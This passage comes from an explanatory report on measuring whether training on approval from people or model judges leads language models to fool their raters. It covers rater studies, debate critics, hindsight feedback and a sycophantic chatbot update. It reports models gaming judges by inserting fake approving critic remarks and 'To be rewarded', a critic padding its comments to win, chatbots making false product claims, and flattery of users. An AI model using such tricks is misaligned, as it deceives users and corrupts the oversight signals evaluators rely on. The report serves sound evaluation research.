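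| Raters | Wrong outputs per model, 29.6% → 47.9% | Wrong outputs per model, 30% → 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect the same for all raters | 107 | 1,370 |
| 100 raters | 113 | 4,700 |
| 35 raters | 126 | Unattainable |
| 10 raters | 227 | Unattainable |

Under these assumptions, detecting the smaller rise takes more than 70 raters, no matter how many outputs each judges. The true variation isn't known in advance, so an evaluator should estimate it from a pilot and repeat the calculation with higher and lower values. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* uses simulation for more complicated designs. It generates 200 artificial experiments for each combination of raters, items and effect size, and counts how many give a significant result.

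Measuring small effects takes many hours of rater time. Judging 1,370 wrong outputs from each model takes 137 hours at three minutes per verdict, or about 457 hours at ten. The raters also need to see correct outputs, both to measure the true positive rate and to keep them from learning that every output is wrong. Including equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs would double the time.

### What to fix before collecting verdicts

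Chance differences in which raters judge which outputs can look like exploitation. Suppose half the raters accept 60% of wrong answers and the other half accept 30%, whichever model wrote them. If the lenient half happens to judge 60% of the trained model's errors and 40% of the initial model's, the false positive rate will be 48% for the trained model and 42% for the initial one. Random assignment makes such imbalances unlikely in a large study but not in a small one. An evaluator can prevent them by giving every rater the same number of outputs from each model, in random order.

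For each question, the evaluator can randomly assign one rater to the initial model's answer and another to the trained model's, so that no rater sees the same question twice. Across the study, each rater still judges answers from both models.

Choices made after seeing the data can also create an apparent effect. An evaluator who tries four confidence cut-offs and three rules for excluding raters has 12 possible analyses. If these were independent and training had no effect, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 46% of the time. Analyses of the same verdicts are related, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. Before collecting any verdicts, the evaluator should therefore write down:

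- the confidence level that counts as approval, and how to treat unsure raters
- the main measure, the questions it covers and the weights
- the rules for excluding raters or verdicts
- the numbers of raters and outputs, and when to stop collecting data
- the statistical analysis, including how it allows for repeated judgments.

Zhang's study follows this practice by labelling each claim as confirmatory if he planned the test before the relevant data existed, and as exploratory otherwise. Exploratory findings can still be useful because they suggest new tests. For example, an evaluator might notice in the results that only long answers became more convincing, then test this on new questions.

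A plan should also specify what would count as evidence that training had no important effect. Zhang decided in advance to count the models trained on weak tests as no worse if their disadvantage was reliably below 1.5 points. The observed gap was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. If a rater study had 100 wrong outputs per model and found a false positive rate of 40% both before and after training, the upper bound on the increase would be about 11 points, even before allowing for differences between raters, so the study could not rule out a moderate rise in accepted errors.

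## Measuring without human raters or without an answer key

Ruling out even a moderate effect can take hundreds of hours of rater time, and many tasks have no answer key, so researchers sometimes use substitutes. A language model can judge outputs in place of people, which saves rater time, but people might not make the same mistakes. A later outcome, such as whether a purchase met the buyer's needs, can replace the answer key, but it depends on what the user did as well as what the model wrote.

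### A language model in place of the raters

With a model judge and an answer key, an evaluator can compute p, t and f as before, for every checkpoint and on thousands of outputs. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in August 2026 in the mathematics run described earlier. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the model in training was comparable to the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that were favourable. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

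They track the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the answer key. In the notation used here, with a for the approval rate,

MCC = (t − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))]

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge who guesses has an MCC of 0. The MCC combines both kinds of mistake, so a fall in it does not by itself show exploitation. Suppose half the outputs are correct, t is 0.70 and f is 0.40, which gives an MCC of 0.30. The MCC falls to 0.10 if f rises to 0.60, but also if f stays at 0.40 and t falls to 0.50.

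In this run, the reward (essentially the judge's approval rate) rose while correctness fell, which resolves the ambiguity. If f had not risen, only a higher t could have raised approval, and a higher t would also have raised the MCC, as long as more than half the answers were correct and the judge accepted more than half. But the MCC fell steadily, so the judge must have accepted a growing share of the wrong answers.

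### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate would protect the judge. The same model now wrote a solution as the solver and a short comment on it as the critic, and the judge read both. If a share r of the judge's verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. The critic therefore gained from every verdict against the solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

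Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's reward and training on correctness (2.1 of 4.7 points). With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, and the MCC remained stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

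The 45% figure is imprecise because each peak is uncertain by a point or more and the 77.3% comes from a single run. The published intervals are also too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because they treat several solutions to one problem as independent.

Debate also trained the solver more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in exploitation may therefore come from less training rather than the critic's comments. A run without the critic at the lower learning rate would help separate these effects.

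The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its comments grew longer until it won on almost all problems. The judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions, which f alone would not reveal. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the critic from dominating, but also left it less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

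In another experiment, the judge was shown two solutions and asked to choose the better one, which is how developers often collect human preferences. The model exploited this judge faster than one that assessed solutions one at a time.

### Whether people would make the same mistakes

These results come from training the solver directly against one judge, so its tricks would have to transfer to affect people, and some look unlikely to. For example, when trained without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

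In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon's work. The solution included remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws, and near the end it repeated the phrase "To be rewarded". The judge accepted it. A person would probably find those passages suspicious but could easily miss the faulty assumption about letter 9.

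A judge's false positive rate can therefore rise much more than people's. In this invented example, both models' answers are all wrong:

| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model judge accepts | 40% | 70% |
| Share of those that people also accept | 60% | 50% |
| Share of the judge's rejections that people accept | 20% | 10% |
| People's false positive rate | 36% | 38% |

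The judge's rate rises by 30 points and people's by only 2. To estimate the middle two rows, an evaluator can have people assess, for each model, a random sample of the wrong answers the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. Checking that the judge agrees with people on the initial model's outputs is not enough, because training favours outputs on which the judge errs. A second model judge not used in training can give an early warning, but it may share the first judge's weaknesses. Until people have judged the outputs, exploitation of people remains a hypothesis, as it does for the rerun by Chandna and colleagues.

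Exploits may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Models trained with the correctness reward did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for models trained with a judge's reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If the same is true of human raters, a few questions on which they are easy to fool could affect a model's answers to many others.

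### A later outcome in place of the answer key

Sometimes the value of an answer depends on what the user does next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how things will turn out. A model can raise that rating by making the user too optimistic, because the rater cannot yet see the consequences. Lang and colleagues model a different limitation, in which the rater cannot see part of what the system did.

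Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on a simulated customer's preferences between pairs of conversations. For the RLHF version, the customer chose immediately after the conversations. For the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customer, so people supplied no training feedback for either version.

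In one simulated conversation with a similar pair of models, the cheapest of three televisions had no stated resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback told the customer that this television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The hindsight model recommended the cheaper of the two televisions that did have 8K.

For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned 100 to each model, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read answers the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

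True utility was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | RLHF model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although the RLHF model left its users much worse off. The published mean and standard deviation of utility imply that at least about 47% of the RLHF model's users bought a product without the feature they needed. For the hindsight model, the minimum is about 6%.

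Immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the RLHF model (p = 0.47), but they did for the hindsight model (p = 0.0005). Liang and colleagues report only the p-values. With 100 people per model, these correspond to correlations of about 0.07 (positive or negative) for the RLHF model and 0.34 for the hindsight model. So even for the hindsight model, an immediate rating was a fairly weak guide to how well the purchase turned out. If both correlations are positive, the difference between them is barely significant.

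The human study did not include the model from before training, so it cannot show how much either kind of training changed people's ratings or purchases. It does show that the timing of the feedback matters, since both versions started from the same model and used the same training method. The simulations partly make up for the missing baseline by showing that, as training on immediate feedback continued, simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell.

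Liang and colleagues also compared the simulated customer with people. In all ten scenarios, each with 30 participants, it preferred the same store as the human majority. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as about 69%.

An outcome can also hide a misleading answer. In one failure the researchers report, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the options had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight model said only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so learning the outcome would not have exposed the false claim or the extra $180. Similarly, a customer who buys nothing has a utility of 0 whether or not the chatbot was honest.

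True utility therefore measures the result of a decision, not the acceptance of wrong answers. An evaluator could measure both in this task, because the product table is an answer key for each claim. The evaluator could ask participants what they thought about the product before revealing the outcome, then calculate the false positive rate as the share of false claims they believed.

### Sales pitches checked by a language model

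Some studies measure human approval but rely on a language model to check the outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, using the choices and comments of simulated customers played by GPT-4o-mini. They prompted the model to stay true to the description.

They then showed people pairs of pitches, one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. El and Zou treat these choices as independent and report a p-value of 0.00016. But the choices came from only 38 people and covered 49 products, with about 19 choices per product. If choices about the same product were correlated at 0.2, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 63%, and chance could explain the preference.

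The evidence on misrepresentation is weaker still. GPT-4o checked each model's pitches for 1,024 products and flagged an average of 2.28% of the initial model's and 2.60% of the trained model's over three runs. That is a relative rise of 14%, but only about three more pitches. The whole increase comes from the first run, in which GPT-4o flagged 18 of the initial model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two runs, it flagged 26 pitches from each model.

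People checked GPT-4o's judgments on 20 of the sales pitches. They agreed with its judgment on eight of the ten pitches it had flagged and all ten it had not flagged. If two in ten flags are wrong, about five of the trained model's roughly 27 flagged pitches are false alarms, which is more than the measured increase. GPT-4o's judgments were also a poor test of accuracy, because it judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, not whether each claim matched the product description.

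Some pitches contained invented details. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. But the human participants did not judge whether claims were true, and if GPT-4o's count is roughly right, misleading claims cannot explain most of their preference. Even if everyone had chosen the trained model's pitch whenever it was misleading, that would account for only about 1.3 of the 6.2 points above 50%. The human result shows that training on simulated customers can carry over to people, but not that false claims persuaded them.

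### A chatbot update that users liked

Approval has also misled the developers of a deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

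The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its assessment was preliminary, and it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks.

Before release, most automated evaluations of the update looked good. A small group of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests track clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update despite these warnings because of the positive user signals. It later called this the wrong decision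 and promised to give more weight to such qualitative warnings.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. That resembles the problem in the shopping study, but OpenAI did not measure what happened to users later.

This episode does not provide a false positive rate because OpenAI did not publish an independent check of the responses or the share of wrong ones that users approved. It also gave no figures for the rise in approval. Some responses, such as those that encouraged someone's anger, had no clear right answer to check them against.

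Clicks are a poor substitute for verdicts because users choose whether to click. Suppose 1,000 users receive a wrong answer, and 400 of them are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 1% of the others click thumbs-down, there are 20 positive clicks and 6 negative ones. About 77% of the clicks are positive, although only 40% of the users were satisfied.

Users' feedback on their own conversations also differs from paid raters' feedback on other people's. A user may know facts about the situation that a paid rater doesn't, but may also enjoy being agreed with and want a particular answer. A paid rater has less reason to be flattered by praise for a stranger's plan, and an evaluator can choose which outputs the rater sees, set a time limit and hide which model wrote each output. The participants in the shopping study fall between the two, because they held the conversations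 themselves, but the researchers gave them the requirement and they weren't making a real purchase.

A model could learn to fool users without fooling paid raters, or the reverse. To test for this, an evaluator could ask consenting users to judge every response in a sample of their own conversations, then show the same responses to paid raters and have experts check whether they are correct. Comparing the two groups' false positive rates before and after training would show whether a rise among users also appears among paid raters, who have no personal stake in the answers.
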